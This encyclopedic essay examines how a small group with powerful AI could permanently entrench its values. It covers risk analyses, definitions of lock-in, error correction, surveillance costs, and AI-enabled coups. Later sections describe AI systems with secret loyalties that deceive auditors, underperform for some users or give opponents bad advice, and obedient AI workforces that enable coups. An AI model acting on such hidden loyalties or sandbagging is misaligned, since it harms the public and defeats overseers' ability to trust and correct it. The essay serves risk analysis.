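# Value Lock-in by Small Groups with Powerful AI

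## The 2022 risk analysis that listed value lock-in as a hazard

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that guide the powerful are very unlikely ever to change. Writers on AI safety worry in particular that a small group could gain control of very capable AI systems, rule with their help, and use them to keep its own values in force permanently. This worry combines two claims, that a small group could take control and that it could then make its values permanent. Many groups have seized power but no regime has been permanent, so evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second.

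Value lock-in is an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. A world of healthy people living under bad rules that no one could ever change would qualify. Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and progress on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Alignment does not protect against lock-in by a small group, because the group would need an aligned AI to preserve its goals.

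The machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included value lock-in in a wider scheme of AI risks in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", posted in June 2022 and revised that September. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) They wrote it as a guide for AI researchers, who they thought lacked a systematic way to discuss unlikely but very damaging outcomes. They borrow concepts from safety engineering, suggest how research today could make later systems safer, and urge safety researchers not to speed up AI's general capabilities in the process. They define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm, and list eight hazards and failure modes, which they call speculative: weaponised AI, the enfeeblement of people who hand too much over to machines, the erosion of shared knowledge, objectives that are poor proxies for human values, value lock-in, abilities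 that emerge unplanned, deception by AI systems, and power-seeking by AI systems.

### From expensive computing to entrenched rule

The entry on value lock-in is one paragraph in an appendix. Its argument starts from the exponentially growing amounts of computing power and data that the strongest AI systems need, which keep newcomers out. Over time, fewer organisations design these systems and fewer people have access to them. A regime that holds them could enforce narrow values through pervasive surveillance and censorship. Overthrowing the regime could be unlikely, especially once society depends on it. Even if the systems' makers know that they are harming others, they have reasons to reinforce their own power and avoid sharing control.

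Hendrycks and Mazeika offer almost no evidence for this chain. They attribute the point about costs only to "some", without naming anyone. They hedge their claims about access, surveillance and the difficulty of overthrow with "may" and "could", and cite nothing for them. The paragraph's only citation supports a different point, that many groups tend to find better goals than one. By contrast, their entry on weaponised AI cites AI pilots that beat humans in simulated air combat, as well as research on automated cyberattacks.

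Other entries in the appendix give a little support to two of the steps. On dependence, the enfeeblement entry describes organisations ceding control to AI to keep up with a faster world, and the people they displace finding it hard to return, though this too is uncited. On the makers' incentives, the power-seeking entry cites a mathematical proof that optimal decision-makers in a broad class of formal models tend to acquire power. But the proof is about idealised agents, and how actual rulers behave is probably better evidence for the claim about people.

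The point about cost is in tension with the weaponisation entry, where Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that stealing a powerful AI system and spreading it widely could be a matter of copy and paste. If so, high costs limit who can build a system first but do much less to limit who can run it a month later. Centralisation then depends on security and access to hardware as well as the price of training.

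In the body of the guide, value lock-in covers two situations. Technology could perpetuate the values of a particularly powerful group, or it could leave several groups stuck in a poor equilibrium that holds even when people try to get out of it. The second situation can occur without a ruler, as in an arms race that every country would like to end but none will leave first. The appendix entry deals only with the powerful group.

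### What counts as locked in

Toby Ord categorises lock-in differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), he treats existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in, in which humanity loses its potential because it is stuck with a bad set of futures. These may contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form that it cannot escape. Ord divides these inescapable dystopias into three types, which the research group Formation Research summarises in its survey of definitions, *what is lock in*. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world on everyone else, which matches Hendrycks and Mazeika's powerful group. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have but they cannot coordinate to change it, which matches the stuck equilibrium. Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide has no counterpart to Ord's desired dystopia, where people mistakenly want the world they live in.

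*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer to that third type. It uses "value lock-in" to mean that a society's current values become fixed because its AI systems are deeply embedded and highly persuasive, which doesn't require a ruling group. If engineers had trained such systems in the 1960s, the systems would have carried that decade's moral defects forward, and many people at the time would have seen no problem.

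Ord's test for lock-in in general is whether key aspects of civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject that test in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They object that it becomes unclear for whom change must be impossible once the world contains AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. They define global value lock-in by probabilities instead. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. This state need not last until the end of time, but it must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

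The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows and gives a further reason not to define lock-in as impossible to change. Such a definition would miss cases he considers central, in which a ruling group could change course at any time but never does.

The probabilistic definition also has drawbacks. Forethought's 2023 paper concedes that it does not distinguish a rash decision to lock in one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to persuasion. MacAskill adds that the definition has no clear threshold, since nobody has specified how large a reduction in uncertainty counts as "significant".

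Hendrycks and Mazeika treat lock-in as a harm, which makes their usage narrower than the 2023 definition, under which a lasting guarantee of basic rights could also be a lock-in. Their usage is also looser, because they set no length of time and no threshold. They write that overcoming the regime could be "unlikely", which is closer to the language of probability than to Ord's. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, use "AI lock-in" differently, to mean people's growing reliance on AI and the loss of skill that follows. In the 2022 scheme that would be enfeeblement.

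### The risk formula

Hendrycks and Mazeika take a formula from disaster management and apply it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

For value lock-in, the hazard is a set of AI systems powerful enough to enforce one group's values. Exposure is the share of humanity within those systems' reach, so a regime confined to one country exposes far fewer people than a world government. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society easier to capture, such as dependence on the systems or weak checks on those who run them. Ability to cope is the capacity to recover, for example by voting the rulers out, overthrowing them, or waiting for successors who may be better.

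Permanence affects the last term, ability to cope. If that term falls from 1 to 0.1, the risk rises tenfold, and at 0.01 it rises a hundredfold. A permanent lock-in allows no recovery, so the term goes to zero. Taken literally, the formula would then make the risk infinite however improbable the takeover, which is a reason to use it as a checklist rather than a calculation. The formula also has no term for uncertainty about whether a given regime would be permanent, so someone who gives permanence a one-in-ten chance has to account for that separately.

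The formula separates the two claims behind the worry. The terms in the numerator cover whether a small group could take control, and the denominator covers whether it could lock in its values. The terms can move together, though, because one technology could both raise vulnerability and lower the ability to cope. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rule with far fewer supporters and would then help that leader keep the same values in place.

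### Whether many groups find better goals than one

Hendrycks and Mazeika rely on the premise that active collaboration among many groups with varying goals may produce better goals. They need this premise because permanence alone does not explain why a small group's values would be worse to lock in than anyone else's. The one source they cite for the premise is *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey of mathematical results about group decisions.

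The Marquis de Condorcet published the original theorem in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. Under those assumptions a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

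0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the panel is right 64.8% of the time, and a panel of 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the panel of three is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352), which is worse than any one of them alone.

It is unclear which of these panels humanity resembles on moral questions. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe in a later appendix that moral attitudes on numerous issues have changed within a few decades and that moral catastrophes may be going on now. If people are more often wrong than right, pooling their judgments makes a wrong result more likely. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter with the same title as their encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann report an argument that such incompetence is unstable, because a voter who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse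 all her judgments. But she has to discover it first, and nobody gets the kind of feedback on questions of value that a weather forecaster gets the next day.

The independence assumption is even harder to defend. Voters share evidence, language and concepts, and any common influence makes them err together. If three judges all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, their majority is right no more often than a single judge. Partial copying can also cancel the advantage of a larger group. In a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. If the voters and the leader would each be right 60% of the time on their own, and that probability exceeds one in six, even an unlimited crowd does no better than the leader. Persuasive AI could act as such a leader. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that people's beliefs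 will depend almost entirely on which AI systems they use most.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's repair allows for common influences and assumes only that circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. Larger groups then still do better, but their reliability levels off below certainty. This version still requires voters to be equally competent. When they aren't, a larger group can do worse. If a judge who is right 90% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. An unusually wise small group could therefore judge better than a large one, but there is little reason to expect the group that wins power to be unusually wise. MacAskill thinks would-be dictators are more likely than average to be narcissistic, sadistic or psychopathic.

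All of this assumes that questions of value have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as the most controversial premise of jury theorems. A standard that a society has constructed for itself would satisfy the premise, as long as it exists before the vote, so the premise does not require moral facts independent of all human opinion. But if values are only preferences, the majority has no correct answer to find. In a variant of the theorem, each person judges what is good for themselves, and the majority tends to find what is good for most of them. This variant does not account for how much each person stands to gain or lose.

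Even on a charitable reading, the citation fits the premise badly. Condorcet's voters share one aim and differ in their judgment of how to meet it, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika's groups have different aims and collaborate to form new ones instead of voting on two given ones. MacAskill gives two better reasons for the same conclusion, neither of which requires independent voters. Moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people must justify their views against opposing arguments that a dictator never has to hear. A dictatorship also forgoes the gains from compromise between moral outlooks, where each side gives way on what matters less to it.

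### Research directions and the x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe twelve research problems and connect four of them to value lock-in. Work on moral decision-making would build models that allow for uncertainty about ethics, perhaps through a "moral parliament" in which sub-agents represent different moral beliefs. Work on value clarification would build AI that does moral philosophy, so that humanity's values improve before strong AI amplifies whatever values people hold at the time. Work on interpretable uncertainty would make systems show clearly and accurately how unsure they are. Work on cooperative AI would help groups get out of bad equilibria. Hendrycks and Mazeika give value clarification and cooperative AI the lowest mark for tractability on their rough scale.

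These projects are suited to the stuck equilibrium, or to a well-meaning developer who might lock in the wrong values by accident. They do much less about a regime that wants narrow values, because it could leave out the moral parliament or appoint its members. None of the four projects deals with who controls the systems, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say, when discussing weaponised AI, that policy is outside their scope.

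Hendrycks and Mazeika also propose an "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-item questionnaire in which researchers assess how their own work affects existential risk. Someone working on value clarification would enter value lock-in under direct effects. The guidance for that item lists "AI-enabled unshakable totalitarianism" as a separate possibility. Another item asks for a scenario in which the work prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Lock-in need not involve such a loss, so the researcher would have to describe a future in which the work is highly beneficial, which the item allows as an alternative. A later item asks whether the work improves general abilities such as reasoning. Work on an AI that does original philosophy might well improve these abilities, and they warn the field against doing that.

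Only one of the five completed sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika supply as examples mentions value lock-in, and it lists it as a danger of the research. The sheet covers outlier exposure, a training technique that they and a colleague published in 2019 to help AI systems detect unusual inputs. They note that the same detectors that could flag a bioweapons plot could also "bolster and entrench totalitarian regimes". They judge that the benefits outweigh this risk, but they don't estimate either.

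## The argument that AI could make values permanent

William MacAskill introduced value lock-in to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022). He compares history to molten glass because society can still take many shapes but may at some point set and become much harder to change. His precedent is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when rival philosophies competed before the culture became rigid. He thinks the whole world is in such a period now, and that AI could end it. People can copy software exactly and move it to new machines, so an AI system built to pursue certain goals could last indefinitely.

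MacAskill rates a change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency, as Plant (2023) explains in a review of his book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Significance is how good or bad the outcome is on average, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency depends on whether it would have happened anyway. If two would-be dictators had identical values, a permanent victory by one over the other would score almost zero for contingency.

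Plant objects that no historical example in the book convincingly scores well on all three. MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early campaigners. Plant replies that even if they brought abolition forward by 300 years, that is a short time for someone who wants to influence the next million years. He suspects that the claim that AI makes the present different is special pleading. MacAskill later answered, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. This analogy shows only that change could stop. For reasons to think AI would stop it, he points to *AGI and Lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, which is dated October 2022 but was released a year later.

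Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with AGI, people could store detailed values without losing any information and build AI-staffed institutions that go on pursuing those values competently. If such an institution already dominated the world, they argue, it could prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it for at least millions of years.

### Why past regimes changed

Foreigners ended many regimes whose rulers hoped they would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face neither kind of pressure, because no country would be outside it.

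Ageing also causes change, because leaders die and their successors may want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems would not age, and spare copies would protect them against accidents and assassins. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also report an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a longer life would help them little while their generals could still remove them. If AI also prevented coups and invasions, however, old age would be the main remaining threat, and ending ageing would add far more than four years.

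New technology changes values too. Agriculture brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Technology would stop changing values in this way once a civilisation had invented every major technology. That could happen much sooner if one coalition had unlimited numbers of loyal AI workers, since no single invention would plausibly let a powerless faction overtake the coalition.

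Rebellions succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels defeat forces that stay loyal to the state. Replacing soldiers and police with AI systems aligned with the regime would remove the first possibility, and a large enough gap in power would remove the second. A rebellion's chances would therefore depend on whether the AI systems stay loyal and whether the regime is already dominant.

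### Storing values without loss

Writing preserves only an outline of what people value. Nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a dilemma that modern technology has created. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that answers such questions, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that has discussed many borderline cases with the founders.

Digital error correction would protect the stored mind from decay. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit of data and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

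3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

The figure is about 0.001% for a majority of five and about 0.00003% for a majority of seven. If the 1% applied to each year and the institution replaced faulty copies annually, it would lose a bit stored three times about once in 3,400 years and a bit stored seven times about once in three million years. The same method can protect computation if several machines perform each part of a calculation and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so even very large calculations remain affordable.

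These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy stored on it. The copies therefore have to be far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Keeping AI systems faithful

An institution has to give its AI systems the right values before it needs to worry about those values changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and their values could differ slightly from the founders'. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rival systems. If even this proved too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, rather than politics returning to normal.

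Error correction keeps data intact and programs running correctly, but it doesn't stop a program from changing its own values. An AI system that governs has to learn new facts and adjust its habits. People's values seem to be spread across the same intuitions and habits of thought that experience changes. If AI systems are similar, learning could shift their values without any data errors, and the backups would then preserve the shifted values. The concepts behind a goal can also change. For example, an AI system instructed to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a thousand copies of one digital person get a thousand votes.

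One remedy is to start up an original copy that has learned nothing since its creation, tell it only what it needs to know, and let it judge. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. For routine work, the institution could keep returning its systems to a well-tested state and have less experienced copies supervise any that need long experience. However, after a million years of change, the original copy might have a lot to learn, and the briefing could alter its values.

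The institution could also brief many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and follow the majority. This removes random drift, just as it removes random errors in data. It fails if one persuasive argument moves every copy in the same direction, because their errors are then not independent.

A cautious institution could protect its values by avoiding arguments about them. It could train simple AI systems to recognise and block troublesome ideas, halt philosophical inquiry, or even stop technological progress so that new dilemmas never arise. This could preserve values that would not withstand scrutiny. The method matters most if careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, because an institution whose values differ from those conclusions could then keep its values only by refusing to reflect.

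The economist Robin Hanson criticized this part of the argument on the day MacAskill's book came out, in the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He thinks MacAskill is too quick to infer stable values from immortality. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and software is immortal but "consistently rots". The best reply is that *AGI and Lock-in* relies on much more than immortality. An AI can be reset to an earlier state and tested in thousands of copies, which no firm can do with its staff or founder. Hanson's point about software is harder to answer, because old programs often fail when the systems around them change, and an original copy of an AI judge would face the same problem in a changing society. A regime could solve this by stopping society from changing, but only if it had enormous power.

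### Preventing disruption

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power over the world, that can make any number of loyal AI systems. Natural disasters would pose little threat to it. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mainly by blocking sunlight for years, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy.

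The institution could guard against human opponents by assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost roughly $10 an hour to rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation had historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, so after ten years the cost would be between $300 and $15,000 a year. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, or from leaving to settle space. They are most doubtful about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided world would survive.

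The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects to the assumption of dominance. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he points out that the claim about millions of years begins with most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution. The danger would then arise only in something close to world peace, which he thinks is utopian to expect while climate change puts states under stress. He is right that *AGI and Lock-in* does not forecast such an agreement. But a power that became dominant by conquest or by getting far ahead in AI could follow the same steps.

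Schliesser also criticises MacAskill for treating technology as the cause of lock-in and neglecting the institutions that keep values diverse. Writing greatly increased the variety of ideas, and the Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire ruled China. The lock-in argument is compatible with these points, because it requires only that AI help whoever holds power keep their values, whatever those values are. The Chinese example even supports the view that the threat to diversity comes from a single dominant power.

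Holden Karnofsky argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from abroad. Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, suggests some ways this competition could end. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before others might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. These are conjectures about technology that nobody has, and he says only that competition may or may not persist. If it does, he thinks the result could still be predictable, with a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources.

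Hanson likewise doubts that any one power would become dominant. The only route to dominance he finds in MacAskill's book is a sudden takeoff, in which one AI system quickly outgrows the rest of the world, and he thinks that is unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to the claim that lock-in could last forever, but it doesn't rule out a lock-in lasting millions of years.

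### How confident the 2022 argument is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the steps on storage and disruption but less certain that AI systems can be kept faithful. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and add the risks of meeting aliens and of unpredictable physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and they put the probability at 20% or more even on a cautious reading.

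Those judgments concern whether such a society could exist. The chance that a small group will create one is lower, because the group would also have to gain dominance and want permanence. The paper discusses likelihood only briefly, noting among other things that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and above 99.99% within ten thousand. But the yearly chance may not stay fixed, and people who feared lock-in could try to reduce it.

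### Lock-in escape velocity

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025), MacAskill weakens the claim he defends. He now looks for events that could easily have gone another way and that predictably affect how good the future is for much of civilisation's lifetime. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still matter millions of years later.

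MacAskill also describes ways values could be locked in without a single ruler. One country could use AI to make its values permanent at home and then keep its share of world power. Two countries could build a treaty into all their military and police AI, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. These possibilities partly answer Hanson, although MacAskill still expects very fast AI progress to leave one country or alliance far ahead.

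A dictator might not need surveillance either. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, people who gave every new mind their own moral views would end moral progress if it depends on new generations looking at moral questions afresh.

A regime could also become permanent in stages, an idea from *AGI and Lock-in* that MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government can at first secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. They need no grand plan at the start. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's version, a dominant institution first secures a few decades, then uses them to extend its expected lifespan to a few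 hundred years, and so on. They add that AGI could compress so much upheaval into a few years that rulers might have to invest in stability to survive.

Doubling the length of each stage does not by itself make a regime permanent. If the leaders had a 90% chance of surviving each stage, they would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The argument therefore holds only if the risk falls quickly enough from one stage to the next, which is plausible if AI keeps improving the leaders' means of control but is not guaranteed.

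MacAskill hopes to use the same process for good ends. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (October 2025), he suggests that the leading country could pause frontier AI development for a month, see whether more time would help, and extend the pause if so. A global convention could also adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. Hanson objected to the 2022 book that a central power strong enough to protect a long period of reflection could lock in its own values, and the same objection applies here. Short terms reduce this danger only if someone other than the central power can refuse to renew them.

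MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ in worth, to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover, but gives no calculation.

### A model of AI assistants and social norms

Values could also get stuck without anyone intending it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from July, models what happens when everyone has a personal AI assistant. It simulates 1,000 people and represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point represents the values that would serve people best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. People's values drift towards that point as they learn, towards their neighbours' values, and towards their assistant's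 picture of them. The assistant builds this picture from a running average of the person's past values, so the picture is always somewhat out of date.

When conditions change at a steady speed *v*, people's values trail behind by a distance of

*v* × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture, and *w* is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. At the model's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05), people are 40 time steps behind. Without the assistant's influence they would be 20 steps behind, and with α at 0.5 they would be 120.

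Tomašev and colleagues then let institutions respond to what people value. Assistants slow changes in people's values, which slows institutions, and slower institutions give people less reason to change. They call this loop "double stagnation". If institutions respond as quickly as people learn, social conditions change at half the speed that outside forces would otherwise produce when there is no AI influence, a third of that speed with the default assistant, and a seventh with the more influential one.

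This loop slows change but does not by itself make people's values more alike. Social pressure can, and so can a developer that gives every assistant the same fixed "constitution" of values. For example, two groups with no contact might live in circumstances that favour values of +1 and −1, while the constitution is set at 0. If the constitution shapes the assistants as strongly as their users do, then with the default settings the groups move to +0.5 and −0.5, halving the distance between them.

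The model is a set of equations with assumed settings and uses no data on real users. It also assumes that changing conditions always point to better values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society were abandoning human rights, assistants that anchored people to their old values could be protective. Because the model's population is fixed, its results apply only within about a generation.

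Much of the "lock-in" in the model is delay. After a single shock, people in the basic version always catch up eventually, because the assistants learn their new values. A fixed constitution has a more lasting effect because it pulls on everyone's values until the developer changes it. How much it narrows the range of values across a society would depend on how many people use that developer's assistants, since rival developers with different constitutions would pull their users in different directions.

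## How a small group could gain control

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that some institution already dominates the world. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers paid more attention to how a small group could take control in the first place.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a small group's path to control could begin with good intentions. A government that fears AI-assisted terrorism might expand surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority, measures that would also suit a totalitarian regime. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 entry on value lock-in, fewer people have access because costs rise, not because of a fear like this.

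The 2023 overview also argues that such a regime could be smaller than earlier ones, because AI could monitor a population without millions of willing officials, and that the regime could outlive its dictator. Companies with powerful AI could likewise leave citizens with little say in politics. Values could even be locked in by accident, because AI systems learn prejudices in training that are hard to remove completely.

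Hendrycks and colleagues mostly discuss governments and companies that already hold power. They call democracies highly vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding, but they don't explain how a would-be dictator would get past courts, elections and an army that might refuse to help. They also recommend restricting access to dangerous AI, so the risk of a small group gaining control comes partly from a policy they support. They acknowledge that governments would have to balance the dangers of wide access against those of concentrated power.

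### Why coups need people

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that very advanced AI would make such coups possible even in established democracies.

Tom Davidson describes two kinds of ordinary coup in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

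Both kinds need cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak documents, and workers can strike. But plotters don't need most of the army on their side. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups in terms of what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the new government. They often capture radio stations to do this. Rose Hadshar gives some extreme cases in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

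Holding on to power takes more people than seizing it. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave way to a more democratic government because the country was doing badly and much of society would not cooperate. In mature democracies, plotters rarely manage to seize power at all, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. AI could therefore make the most difference in the countries where military coups have been rarest.

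If AI systems replaced soldiers, a coup would no longer depend on soldiers' consciences or on what they expect one another to do. If AI also replaced officials and workers, the new rulers could ignore resignations and strikes, and could eventually discard the people who had helped them. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed with only 10% of military AI loyal to its leaders, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Making inaction the default for military robots could therefore let a coup succeed, even though it sounds cautious.

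### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Singular loyalty is an AI workforce's open obedience to one leader or small group. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure for military and government AI to obey the law instead, but they think that pressure could fail. Leaders benefit from obedient systems even if they aren't planning a coup. It is also hard to specify what an AI soldier should do when its orders conflict with the law, or when two authorities disagree about what the law is. In a war, a government might deploy the systems before settling these questions. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders, although nobody built them for a coup.

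An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the head of an AI company whose AI systems have taken over research from human staff. With few people left to notice, the executive could have those systems pass on a secret loyalty to later generations, some of which might run a country's weapons. In April 2025 they thought this was very difficult to do unnoticed, since known examples of AI trained to deceive were basic and easy to discover.

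It will stay difficult only if detection keeps up with concealment. Testers could try a system in a huge range of situations, study its inner workings, or look for traces in its training data. But outside auditors might get too little access, or have much weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. So a company's lead over its auditors could matter as much as the quality of detection methods.

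Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities that nobody else has. It would be dangerous even if no army used autonomous weapons, because superhuman help with strategy, persuasion and hacking would be valuable in an ordinary power struggle. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one national project. Fewer people inside each developer might also have access. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers would no longer need to use the best models, and a company might reserve dangerous capabilities for a few executives and officials.

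One developer could also pull far ahead in an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI does AI research. Davidson gives a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates that research. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between the language model GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart.

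Other trends point towards wider access. A dataset of the most expensive AI models includes four developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty after 2020. The computing power needed for a given level of performance also falls by about two-thirds each year, so groups with less money can often match the leaders' abilities one or two years later. Davidson and colleagues think the trends towards concentration are stronger. Their case depends heavily on how fast AI progresses, because a rival a year behind could still compete seriously in normal times but not in an intelligence explosion.

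The three risk factors reinforce one another. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could order it to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI. A president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could use it to help persuade the army to adopt obedient systems. Secretly loyal AI could create exclusive access by fully helping the person it secretly serves while underperforming for everyone else or giving opponents bad advice.

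Davidson and colleagues are most worried about the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Company leaders are best placed to make AI systems secretly loyal to them, while heads of state have the authority to demand obedience openly. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would at first want much less power than they ended up seizing. They argue that there is an opportunity for a coup but don't estimate how many people would take it.

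### How much work AI could do

To show how completely AI might replace human supporters, Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run by 2030. They start from a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a type of AI chip. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume that the company gets 40% of that in practice:

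10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations a second

Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, a company able to perform 10²³ operations a second could run between 1 million copies of the AI (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ / 10¹³). Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the 1,800 hours of an average US worker, so the company would have the equivalent of roughly 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

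Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible. One to ten billion copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion workers, in a world of about 8 billion people. They argue that recent AI progress fits the lower estimates of how much computation the brain does, and that AI can become more efficient than a brain by training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

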